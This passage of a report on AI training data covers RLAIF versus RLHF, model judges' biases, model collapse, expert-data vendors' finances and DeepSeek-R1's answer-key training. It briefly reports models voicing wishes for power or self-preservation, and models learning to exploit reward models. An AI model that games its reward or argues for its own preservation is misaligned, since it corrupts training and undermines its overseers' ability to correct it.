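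Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) reported that written principles also stopped models from saying they wanted power or self-preservation, which human feedback does not automatically prevent.

### ChatGPT against crowd workers

Classifying short texts was the crowd platforms' traditional business. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers who were given the same written instructions. The material was 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media companies moderate content. The tasks included deciding whether a text was relevant, what position it took, and which of 14 policy angles it used. The researchers accepted only workers in the United States with Amazon's "Master" status and an approval rate above 90 per cent.

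ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on Mechanical Turk. It cost less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth of the Mechanical Turk price. In 2008, Snow and colleagues had paid crowd workers even less than ChatGPT cost, about an eighth of a cent per label, though for much simpler tasks.

The researchers counted a label as accurate if it matched the one chosen by trained political science students, and they measured accuracy only on texts where two students had agreed. In a new sample of tweets from 2023, ChatGPT judged relevance correctly only 59 per cent of the time, largely because it misclassified tweets about the suspension of particular users.

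In the same study, two crowd workers chose the same label about 56 per cent of the time and two students 79 per cent, while two runs of ChatGPT agreed 91 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. ChatGPT's consistency is weak evidence of quality, because a model run twice is likely to repeat its mistakes. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) similarly warn in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that agreement between people does not show that their labels are valid.

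Other early tests gave similar but weaker results. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes one in which GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one of three yes-or-no tasks and matched them on the other two.

### RLAIF against RLHF

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google directly compared AI and human labels on the same examples, which Bai and colleagues had not done. The Google team took existing human comparisons of Reddit summaries, helpful replies and harmless replies, and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, judge the same pairs. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human choices and another on the AI choices, then used each to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2 model. People evaluated the results, with the same small model before reinforcement learning as the baseline.

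| | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (baseline: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human choices: summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human choices: helpfulness | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human choices: harmlessness | 69.7% | 72.1% |
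| Estimated cost per label | $0.06 | $0.67 |

The differences for summaries and helpful replies were not statistically significant, and in direct comparisons people liked the two kinds of model about equally. The AI labels gave a clear advantage on harmlessness.

Surprisingly, the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices but produced models that people liked just as much. Part of the gap in accuracy is expected, because the human-trained reward models had learned from the same pool of judgements used to test them. The equal ratings also mean that a lab judging a batch of labels has to train a model on them and see what people think of it, not just check how well the labels match human ones.

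The costs are estimates from list prices. Lee and colleagues assumed that each AI label would take two GPT-4 calls, each with 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens. They priced each human label at Google Cloud's rate of about 11 cents per 50 words, using a typical length of 304 words. At those rates, 100,000 comparisons would cost about $6,000 from a model and $67,000 from people. Neither figure includes the cost of setting up the work or training the annotators.

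The order of the two summaries affected the model's choice. When the researchers swapped them, PaLM 2 L chose the same position again, and therefore a different summary, in 18 per cent of cases. The smallest model did so in 56 per cent. The researchers therefore had the model judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which reduces the problem.

With its best instructions, PaLM 2 L agreed with human choices between summaries 78 per cent of the time. In an earlier project, people agreed with each other 73 to 77 per cent of the time. The comparison probably favours the model, because it was tested only on pairs where the human had been confident.

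A judge model did not have to be larger than the model it was training. In one experiment, the small model scored its own replies for helpfulness from 1 to 10 and trained on those scores without a separate reward model. People preferred the trained model to the starting version 66 per cent of the time. All of these tests involved short summaries and chat, and the researchers still recommended trained human experts as the gold standard for medicine, law and employment.

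### Models as judges

Developers also began using models instead of people to compare finished models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) checked GPT-4's verdicts against about 3,000 votes from experts and 3,000 from the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

The researchers also tested the judges for bias. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 only 24 per cent. They then padded answers by repeating a list in different words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91 per cent of cases, and GPT-4 in 9 per cent. The data was too limited to establish whether judges favour their own writing.

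When judging answers to mathematics problems, GPT-4 accepted a wrong one in 14 of 20 trials. The answers it was shown misled it, including on an elementary problem it could solve when asked separately. Asking it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut them to 3.

A judge can therefore agree with people about style and still miss errors of substance. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested this with difficult pairs of answers, only one of which was correct. A judge based on GPT-4o scored 57 per cent overall, and between 51 and 75 per cent depending on the subject, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. All these judges are now obsolete, and their error rates are a poor guide to current models. The precautions remain more relevant, especially swapping the order of the answers and working out a reference answer before grading.

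### Ninety-eight per cent synthetic

According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), models generated over 98 per cent of the data used to turn the pre-trained Nemotron into an assistant. People annotated only about 20,000 items, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for preferences, so the total must have been around a million items or more. A year earlier, Meta had bought 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2.

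The process began with prompts. Mixtral, an open model, listed broad topics and then subtopics, and NVIDIA added some of its own to make 3,000 topics in total. Mixtral wrote questions about each topic and then made them more specific, because its first attempts were usually very short. For mathematics and programming, NVIDIA started from 29,000 keywords. Other steps generated answers and dialogues, removed poor ones and ranked the rest.

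A reward model trained on the 10,000 human preference items did the filtering and ranking. It scored each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so that long answers would not be rated helpful just for their length. It scored 92.0 per cent on RewardBench, a test of how well models pick the better answer, compared with 84.7 per cent for GPT-4o. The human judgements made up about 1 per cent of the data but helped to decide which of the rest was good enough to use.

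NVIDIA also found that Mixtral's answers to synthetic prompts got higher helpfulness scores on average than its answers to real users' requests, which suggested that the synthetic prompts were easier. The company therefore mixed in prompts from real chatbot conversations.

### Model collapse

The main objection is that models trained on models' output may get steadily worse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this effect, which they called model collapse, by training each generation of a model on text written by the previous one. Rare material disappeared first, and the output then drifted away from the original data.

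A bell curve is the simplest case. Draw 100 numbers from one, then fit a new curve using their average and their variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. The numbers always lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one, so the fitted variance comes out 1 per cent too small in expectation. Now discard the numbers, draw 100 more from the fitted curve, and repeat. With n numbers per generation:

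expected variance after t generations = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

After 100 generations of 100 numbers each, about 37 per cent of the variance is left on average (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A few runs that keep much more raise that average, and a typical run keeps only about 13 per cent.

Larger samples greatly slow model collapse. With a million numbers per generation, the expected loss after 100 generations is 0.01 per cent. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) found that a bell curve's spread vanishes after roughly as many generations as there are samples in each one. For text, the time before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original.

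Rare items are therefore the most likely to disappear. If an unusual clause appears once in a collection of contracts, a model that reproduces clauses at their original frequency has about a 37 per cent chance of leaving it out of a new collection of the same size. If the clause appears ten times, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Once a clause disappears, it can't come back unless someone adds real contracts again.

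Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally throw their old data away. They confirmed that models collapse when synthetic data replaces the original data. When they kept the original data and added each new generation of synthetic data to it, models of various sizes and designs avoided collapse.

The bell curve shows why. If the 100 original numbers stay in the pool and each generation adds 100 more, the first fit again loses 1 per cent of the variance. The second uses 200 numbers and loses only a quarter of 1 per cent, and the third loses a ninth:

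share of variance left = (1 − 1/100) × (1 − 1/400) × (1 − 1/900) × …

The losses shrink so quickly that about 98.4 per cent of the variance remains in expectation, however many generations follow.

Other researchers have tried to work out how much real data is enough. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, showed for a simplified language model that collapse is unavoidable with synthetic data alone, and estimated the synthetic share below which a model can avoid it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a newer proof that also requires a non-negligible portion of real data. As a remedy for image generators, it proposes choosing training images by entropy, a measure of variety, instead of using everything the model produces.

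Selection matters for bought data too. In the simplest models of model collapse, all of a model's output goes into the next round of training, whereas Nemotron's reward model discarded poor answers. A filter can add outside information, such as human ratings, but it may also reduce variety if it always favours the same kind of answer.

Developers often train models on output from other companies' models, and *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects. A model may also pick up unwanted traits from the model that generated its training data.

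Developers now follow the advice to mix synthetic and real data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists both in its training data. For example, the synthetic part of one NVIDIA code collection makes up 1.5 per cent of the mix, and the real part makes up 1.6 per cent. Model collapse is therefore a good reason for developers to keep human data, but a weak argument that they must keep buying it at the old rate.

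### Where people still supply the labels

Later work has largely accepted model labels for routine judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that RLAIF can match RLHF on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. It treats the model's choice as an estimate of what a person would choose, which leaves open how errors in that estimate affect training.

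A lab can buy a small number of human labels and use them to correct its AI labels. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer of two equally good contract memos 65 per cent of the time, while lawyers pick it 50 per cent. A few hundred comparisons by lawyers would reveal the difference, and the lab could then adjust 100,000 AI labels. The correction works only if the bias is similar across the whole batch. The review describes research from 2026 that sets out conditions under which combining the two kinds of label can recover people's real preferences.

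The software company Atlassian used this division of labour to make data for testing models rather than training them. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark*, used GPT-4o to label data for 10 of 14 tasks, including spotting toxic language and sorting customer feedback. A second automatic step scored the labels, and human experts checked a selection of those with low confidence scores.

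People labelled two tasks from scratch, which made up about 5 per cent of the items. In one they translated ordinary requests into Atlassian's own query language, and in the other they rated the quality of search queries. The rating task tested how well models work as judges, so a model's ratings could not serve as the answer key. The remaining two tasks were open-ended and had no reference labels.

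*FairJudge* (2026) calls model judges a practical method for evaluation and for training on preferences, but it aims to make them less biased and more consistent. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers first used AI feedback to replace preference labels and later to grade answers against rubrics, which extends reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer.

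It is harder to say how many human comparisons frontier labs still buy. Chalkidis found that the companies in his survey increasingly rely on synthetic data to shape their models' behaviour. They can also use it to train reasoning models' written reasoning without paying people to write examples. But recent company documents disclose so little about human feedback that an outsider can't tell whether a company has stopped buying human judgements or just stopped mentioning them. Chalkidis worries that this lack of disclosure hides the workers involved.

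## Companies that hire experts to train models, 2023 to 2026

By 2023 a lab could get routine labels from a model for far less than a crowd worker charged. It still needed people to judge work that the model did badly, but fewer people could do this as models improved. So labs began paying doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists, and some vendors grew very quickly by recruiting them.

### Why labs went looking for experts

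A reviewer is useful only if they catch the model's mistakes without marking too many correct answers as wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 medical questions and gets 900 right. A careful generalist who judges each answer correctly 80 per cent of the time flags 80 of the 100 wrong answers, but also 180 of the right ones. More than two-thirds of the flagged answers are correct, and training on those flags would teach the model to avoid good answers. A doctor who is right 98 per cent of the time flags 98 wrong answers and only 18 right ones.

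The same generalist would have been worth hiring a few years earlier. If the model had answered only half the questions correctly, 80 per cent of the generalist's flags would have been correct. The generalist's accuracy has not changed, but the model now makes fewer mistakes than the generalist does.

In 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese account of the trade, Mercor's vice-president Chirag Mahapatra says the work is now very different from that on Mechanical Turk. Mercor now recruits people with doctorates from MIT and Harvard, and mathematics olympiad medallists, to write solutions and set the criteria for grading them. Mahapatra was surprised by how many were willing, and thought the pandemic had left some with spare time and a need for extra income.

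Labs also wanted professionals because they hoped to sell models that could do professional work. OpenAI's 2025 GDPval test covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. To cover such a list, a lab needs people from each occupation, and few labs employ many accountants or nurses.

### Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing

Surge AI began as a labelling company. Its founder, Edwin Chen, had worked on content moderation and recommendations at Twitter, Google and Facebook, and had repeatedly struggled to get good human labels in large quantities. He started Surge in 2020 with personal savings and has taken no outside investment, according to Contrary Research, an investor-run research service. OpenAI became a customer in 2021 and Anthropic in 2022.

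Surge charges by the project, and its prices range from one and a half to ten times those of its competitors. It pitches to the labs' data scientists, who are more likely to notice better data and argue for paying more. Its contract with Google began with a two-hour call to one search researcher and grew to over $100 million a year. Surge recruits its more than one million workers through a subsidiary called Data Annotation, whose website does not mention Surge.

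The expertise that Surge sells is sometimes familiarity with a culture. In 2022 its workers rechecked GoEmotions, a Google dataset of Reddit posts that people in India had labelled by emotion, and judged 30 per cent of the labels badly wrong. For example, the sarcastic post "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" had been labelled as love. Surge was using the results to advertise its service, but this mistake is easy to recognise.

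Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha founded Mercor in January 2023 as a recruitment agency that matched Indian programmers with American start-ups over WhatsApp. Contrary Research reports that the first client paid $500 a week for a developer and that Mercor kept about 30 per cent. The founders could not interview every candidate themselves, so by the middle of the year they had built software to conduct the interviews. In 2024 and 2025 they used the same system to find experts for AI labs. Mercor mostly bills by the hour, adding a mark-up to what it pays the expert.

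Handshake has run a careers site for students since 2014, and its network reaches 18 million students and alumni. It started selling training data in 2025. Its advantage was that it already knew what millions of people had studied, so it could look for chemistry graduates without advertising for them.

Turing, founded in 2018, originally matched companies with software engineers. In 2022 OpenAI hired it to help train Codex, a model that writes code, and Turing shifted to paying engineers to produce training data. It has since expanded beyond coding and has a pool of more than three million developers.

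Two smaller rivals are micro1 and Toloka. micro1, founded in 2022, also started in recruitment, with an AI interviewer called Zara. The Russian search company Yandex launched Toloka in 2014 as a crowd-work platform similar to Mechanical Turk, and Toloka later added experts.

Many of these companies were recruiters. Scale and Appen had spent years building software to divide work into small pieces, but when the work needed a cardiologist, the hard part was finding one.

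### China's new vendors

硅星人Pro puts the Chinese market six months to a year behind the American one. In September 2026, UniPat, then less than a year old, was reportedly in talks to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba leading the investment. Its founder, Li Kuan, had worked on Alibaba's Qwen models. UniPat has published ExpertEval, a test with 3,213 cases from medicine, finance and law and an average of about 22 grading criteria per case.

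Humanlaya looks for the internal records of bankrupt companies, preferably ones that had about 100 employees at their peak. The emails, chats and business records show how employees passed work to each other. Copula Lab, whose founders came from the model developer MiniMax, is building long financial tasks in Chinese. Experts supply the reference material and grading rules for these tasks.

People in the Chinese data trade quoted 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour in an application, and around 10,000 yuan for a record of every step of a work task. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all bought more data from outside suppliers in 2026, but Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, seldom buys any. American vendors also want this business, and Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as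 Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### A project from the vendor's side

Suppose a lab asks for 5,000 contract review tasks within eight weeks. Each task takes one lawyer four hours to write and solve, and another lawyer an hour to check. The vendor pays both $85 an hour, which was Mercor's average rate in October 2025, so each task costs $425 in labour. If the lab rejects one in ten, the vendor has to make about 5,560 tasks to deliver 5,000, which takes roughly 27,800 hours. If each lawyer can spare 15 hours a week, the vendor needs about 230 lawyers.

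The hard part is recruiting experts quickly. Orders often arrive without warning, and when a project needs experts in a field where Mercor has few contacts, its staff sometimes stay near the customer until they have found enough people. For ordinary projects, the company advertises the work and candidates apply through its website.

Every candidate then has a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which reads their CV, asks about their skills and follows up on the answers. Candidates can retake the interview up to three times. Some roles also require a written exercise in which the candidate assesses a model's answer against a list of criteria. Mercor reuses the results, so a doctor who has passed an assessment of diagnostic reasoning does not have to take it again for the next medical project. Automation allowed Mercor, with a team of about 50, to assess 468,000 applicants by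 February 2025.

Surge's subsidiary gives applicants a trial of the kind of work they would do on the project, because an interview can't show whether someone will do it well. A good lawyer, for example, may write poor exam questions. People who join a Mercor project also go through identity and background checks, and sign agreements on confidentiality and on who owns what they write.

In production, the lawyers write tasks, solutions and grading criteria. A complicated task may have 40 or 50 criteria, sometimes more than 100, and having so many raises its price. Surge monitors the work with hidden tests, reviews by other people and software that tracks each worker's performance. The lab then checks the work itself before accepting the delivery.

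Whether the vendor or the lab pays for rejected tasks depends on how the vendor charges. In the example, labour costs $425 ÷ 0.9, or about $472, per accepted task, and a vendor that wants to keep a third of its revenue would charge about $705. If the lab rejects a quarter of the tasks instead of a tenth, the labour cost rises to $567, and a vendor with a fixed price per task would keep about 20 per cent of what it bills. A vendor that bills by the hour passes the extra cost on to the lab, at least until the lab notices the increase.

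The lab's needs also change during and after the project. It won't buy the same material twice, so a vendor that has delivered data on one branch of contract law has to offer another. The lab can also make more data from what it has bought, and 硅星人Pro describes customers turning 100,000 items into 300,000 by varying their form. The vendor may need people with different skills too. Mahapatra said a good Python programmer used to be enough, but customers now want to see how someone connects a company's customer database to its other software.

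Vendors can withstand these swings because they hire most of their workers as contractors. When a project ends, the vendor stops paying them and they lose the income. In October 2025 Mercor paid more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 contractors, at an average of $85 an hour. That averages about three or four hours a week each, though some must have worked far more and many others not at all.

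### How $100 is divided

Companies in this business usually report gross revenue, which is everything they bill, rather than net revenue, which is what they have left after paying the data workers. According to TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*, Mercor said that auditors recommend reporting gross revenue and that Surge and Scale do the same.

Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in the whole of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same documents, adds that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was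 about 27 per cent in 2025 and 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

Of every $100 that Mercor billed a lab in 2025, about $73 went to direct costs, mainly experts' pay, leaving $27. By the second quarter of 2026, direct costs had fallen to $67, leaving $33. The remainder has to cover Mercor's own staff, offices, lawyers and computing before there is any profit. Computing is a large expense. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries.

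A lawyer earning $85 an hour cost the lab about $116 an hour at Mercor's 2025 margin and costs about $127 at its 2026 margin. But the margin could also have risen because Mercor paid people less for similar work, or because it sold more products that need less labour. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

In February 2024 Mercor reportedly added a mark-up of about 35 per cent to pay. At that rate, it would bill $135 for $100 of pay and keep $35, or 26 per cent of the bill, which is close to the 27 per cent margin in the 2025 accounts. Contrary's profile also calls the 35 per cent Mercor's "take rate", which would normally mean it keeps $35 of every $100 billed.

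Mercor forecasts a gross margin of 46 per cent in 2027 and 56 per cent in 2030. To reach those margins, it has to sell something other than experts' hours. It could pay experts once to make a dataset and sell copies to several customers. Mercor already does this with some datasets, but the small number of frontier labs may limit how much it can earn this way. If exclusive datasets cost four to five times as much as shared ones, as exclusive environments do, a vendor needs four or five buyers to earn as much from sharing a dataset as from selling it exclusively.

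### Revenues and valuations

Vendors often quote annualised revenue, which is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Mercor's reached $2 billion in June 2026, which implies about $167 million for that month, but its monthly average for the first half of the year was $102 million. June was so far above the average because the company was growing fast. If a big customer left, monthly revenue would fall just as far below the average.

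Most of the figures below come from Contrary's profiles and the reports on Mercor's documents. Handshake's revenue figures come from The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Mercor's 2025 revenue and both of its net figures are calculated from the growth rate, the margin and the share paid to contractors.

| Vendor | Date | Gross revenue | Net revenue | Valuation |
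|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 2024 | $1.2bn for the year | Not published | None |
| Surge | September 2025 | Not published | Not published | $24bn, a Forbes estimate |
| Mercor | 2025 | About $361m for the year | About $98m | $10bn in October |
| Mercor | January to June 2026 | $614m for six months | About $205m | None |
| Mercor | November 2026 | Not published | Not published | $20bn |
| Handshake | January 2022 | No AI data business yet | None | $3.5bn |
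| Handshake | January 2026 | $550m annualised | Not published | None |
| Handshake | Mid-2026 | Nearly $1bn annualised | Not published | None |
| Turing | March 2025 | About $300m annualised, possibly not gross | Not published | $2.2bn |
| micro1 | September 2025 | Not published | Not published | $500m |
| micro1 | August 2026 | $500m annualised | Not published | None |

Surge's valuation is less certain than Mercor's because nobody has bought shares at that price in a funding round. In July 2025 Surge was in talks to raise up to $1 billion, but it had not announced a deal by August 2026. It has not published a revenue figure since 2024, so it is unclear whether it is still the largest vendor.

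On 10 November 2026 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, from investors including NVIDIA, Salesforce and Benchmark. Employees also sold shares in the round, so the company may not have received all of the money. The valuation had doubled in 13 months. It equals 10 times Mercor's annualised gross revenue in June, which would be modest for a fast-growing software company. But Mercor keeps only about a third of that revenue, and the valuation is about 30 times the amount it keeps.

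Gross figures can also make a vendor's expansion look more profitable than it is. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million in September. If the 2025 margin applied throughout, the company's share rose from about $27 million to $122 million a year. Mercor still made a $6 million profit in the first half of 2025.

### Estimates of the market's size

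Published estimates of how much customers spend on this kind of data differ by a factor of more than 20. Contrary's profile of Surge quotes $2.6 billion for data labelling in 2026, rising to around $7 billion by 2031. A broader estimate, which also includes collecting data, was $3.8 billion for 2024 and $17.1 billion for 2030. Contrary's own calculation gives $35 billion to $70 billion for 2026.

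The lowest of these estimates cannot cover all the spending in this market. The five vendors in the table alone bill about twice that much, or about $5 billion a year by their most recent figures: $2 billion for Mercor, $1.2 billion for Surge, $1 billion for Handshake, $500 million for micro1 and $300 million for Turing. This sum is rough, because Surge's number is from 2024 and some of the others multiply a single good month by twelve. It also leaves out Scale and many smaller firms. Contrary suggests that market researchers miss the large private contracts between labs and vendors.

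Contrary's high estimate has a different weakness. It starts with the roughly $700 billion that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle were expected to invest in 2026. It takes half of that, because computing makes up more than half of AI companies' expenses, and then assumes that companies spend 10 to 20 per cent as much on data as on computing:

$700 billion × 50% × 10% = $35 billion

$700 billion × 50% × 20% = $70 billion

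The first number includes investment in data centres that will serve customers for years and run much software unrelated to training models. Applying a share of AI companies' expenses to other companies' investment also makes little sense. The range of 10 to 20 per cent comes from the chief executive of Turing, which sells data. Contrary acknowledges this commercial interest and treats the result as a rough guide.

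A total also depends on whether it counts gross or net revenue. If all five vendors kept a third of what they billed, as Mercor does, their $5 billion of gross revenue would be about $1.7 billion of net revenue. Gross revenue is closer to what labs spend, and net revenue is closer to what is left for the vendors' owners. Estimates may also include or leave out environments, data licensed from companies and the labs' own annotators. For outside vendors of expert data and related products, roughly $5 billion to $10 billion in 2026 fits the known revenues better than any published total.

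### What the labs' own accounts reveal

Adding up what the buyers spend would be a better method, but few of their figures are public. Meta paid Surge $150 million in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic's leaders discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on training environments, but that doesn't show they budgeted the money, which would also have paid for work by specialist software firms.

OpenAI once expected its spending on training data to fall from $500 million in one year to $200 million a year by the late 2020s, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. The forecast is probably old, and it may include text licensed from publishers. The decline looks unlikely so far, since model developers paid one vendor, Mercor, about $559 million in the first half of 2026.

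Anthropic's total costs limit how much it can have spent on data. Epoch AI puts the company's expected costs for 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training and research computing and $2.7 billion for running models for customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff, data and everything else. If Anthropic's spending on data equalled 10 to 20 per cent of its computing costs, it would have come to between $680 million and $1.36 billion, or about a quarter to a half of the remainder. The upper end seems unlikely, because the remainder also has to cover the salaries of one of the best-paid workforces in the industry.

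Newer figures are available because Anthropic has filed to go public. It submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it a week later with accounts to the end of September. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, gives revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which implies costs of $34.5 billion. Computing and infrastructure accounted for $18.8 billion. The other $15.7 billion covers pay, shares for employees, large charitable donations, sales costs and bought data, which Sacra does not list separately.

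The Turing rule would put Anthropic's data spending for those nine months between $1.9 billion and $3.8 billion. The accounts are consistent with that range but don't confirm it. Every $100 million Anthropic spends on data is about half of one per cent of its computing bill, and better data could make the computing more productive, so a lab might not worry about the price of an expert's time.

### Can the vendors keep their customers?

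Mercor got about 91 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. It names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers. If five labs contributed equally to that 91 per cent, losing one would cut Mercor's revenue by about 18 per cent. Surge depends on a similarly small group of customers, most of which also buy from its rivals.

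AI labs can easily change vendors. The Information's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* reports that individual teams or researchers at Anthropic often make their own deals and have tried many start-ups. At OpenAI, a central data team manages the suppliers. Many contracts are worth hundreds of thousands or a few million dollars, so a new vendor can quickly reach $10 million in annualised revenue, and an established one can lose as much, without any lab making a strategic decision. The article concludes that the vendors lack a lasting advantage over competitors.

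Handshake's annualised revenue from training data grew from between $5 million and $10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year. micro1 had raised only $41.6 million when it reached $500 million. Their rapid growth suggests that another company with a good list of experts could take business from them just as quickly.

Several customers have left these companies. Cohere, a Canadian model developer, was pleased with Surge's data at first but moved its annotation in-house in 2023. OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025 after four years. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta's business because of a data breach. Buyers also check the data more carefully. Chinese developers have begun testing whether a vendor's data improves their models, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was poor.

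None of these losses shows that labs need less expert data overall. OpenAI kept buying from Mercor and another vendor, Invisible, after it left Surge. Mercor's annualised revenue reached $2 billion about three months after the breach. Mercor estimates that labs have only 2 to 5 per cent of the data they will eventually need, though as a seller it has an incentive to keep that figure low. Still, the steady move from one profession to the next does give vendors new things to sell.

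Established vendors also have advantages that a newcomer can't copy quickly. They know which of their lawyers deliver good work on time and which submit work that only looks plausible, and each project adds to those records. Foody writes that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, but a list of names is worth much less than a record of their work. Spread equally across five million people, Mercor's contractor pay for the first half of 2026 would come to about $82 each, less than an hour's wages at its 2025 average.

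Vendors also try to influence what labs think they need. Mercor and Surge publish benchmarks that show where models fail at professional work, then sell data that could help correct those failures. When OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in July 2026, both cited GDP.pdf, Surge's test of how well models understand documents. The citations are good publicity for Surge, but a lab can use a free test and buy its training data elsewhere. OpenAI had already stopped using Surge when it cited the test.

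Mercor plans to depend less on foundation-model developers. It lists the bank Citi, the investment firm Blue Owl and the payments company Ramp among its customers, and expects start-ups and large companies to bring in more revenue than foundation-model developers by 2028. It forecasts that those developers will account for less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

If the 91 per cent share also applied in June 2026, labs were paying Mercor about $1.8 billion a year and its other customers were paying about $180 million. For the labs' share to fall below a third, the other customers would have to pay more than $3.6 billion a year, or 20 times as much, even if the labs' spending stopped growing. The forecast could also be met if the labs spent much less. An ordinary company may need a few hundred examples to test an AI agent on its own procedures, whereas a lab buys new material for one profession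 after another.

The recent growth is real, and labs that left one vendor have so far mostly kept buying from others, so demand for experts looks more secure than any one vendor's share of it. Investors have valued Mercor at about 30 times its net revenue, even though its largest customers can replace it within weeks. Those investors are betting that labs will keep buying and that they will keep buying from Mercor.

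## Tests and rubrics take over the grading, from late 2024

From late 2024, while vendors were recruiting experts, labs increasingly used automatic checks to score models' work. They needed experts to write the problems and scoring methods, and fewer people to judge answers.

Barber and Denain trace the change to OpenAI's o1, which was trained on mathematics and programming problems. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. They attribute 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models to post-training and more reinforcement learning.

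### Training against an answer key

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, from a pre-trained model without using demonstrations. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and a program compared the final answer with the correct one or ran the code against tests. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. The model could also earn a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but nothing graded the reasoning itself.

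R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and attempted 32 problems about 16 times each per step, making about 5.3 million attempts in total. Lee and colleagues estimated that one human comparison costs 67 cents, so the same number of human judgements would cost about $3.6 million. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek suggests that human demonstrations can hold a model back, because people's written solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that help a model to reason.

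DeepSeek did not use a reward model for these problems because it had found that models learn to exploit one during long training. A program that compares two numbers is harder to exploit, although a faulty test will reward wrong answers every time. The method also requires problems with answers that are easy to check, so DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs. It had 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles.

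DeepSeek also had one of its earlier models write programs that generated test cases for 7,655 competition problems whose tests were not public. The company threw out cases that correct solutions failed, then selected from the rest those that exposed faulty solutions.

### What R1 used human data for

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For the second model, R1, human annotators rewrote some of this reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A model then imitated their versions to rewrite more examples, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning on a few thousand of these examples made the model better at following instructions, but its AIME score fell to 59.0 per cent. Another round of reinforcement learning raised it to 74.0.

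DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 demonstrations. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems that a model had solved correctly. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation, and annotators checked the reasoning that a model had added to some of them. A final round of reinforcement learning used a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 comparisons made by DeepSeek's V3 model rather than by people.

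| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
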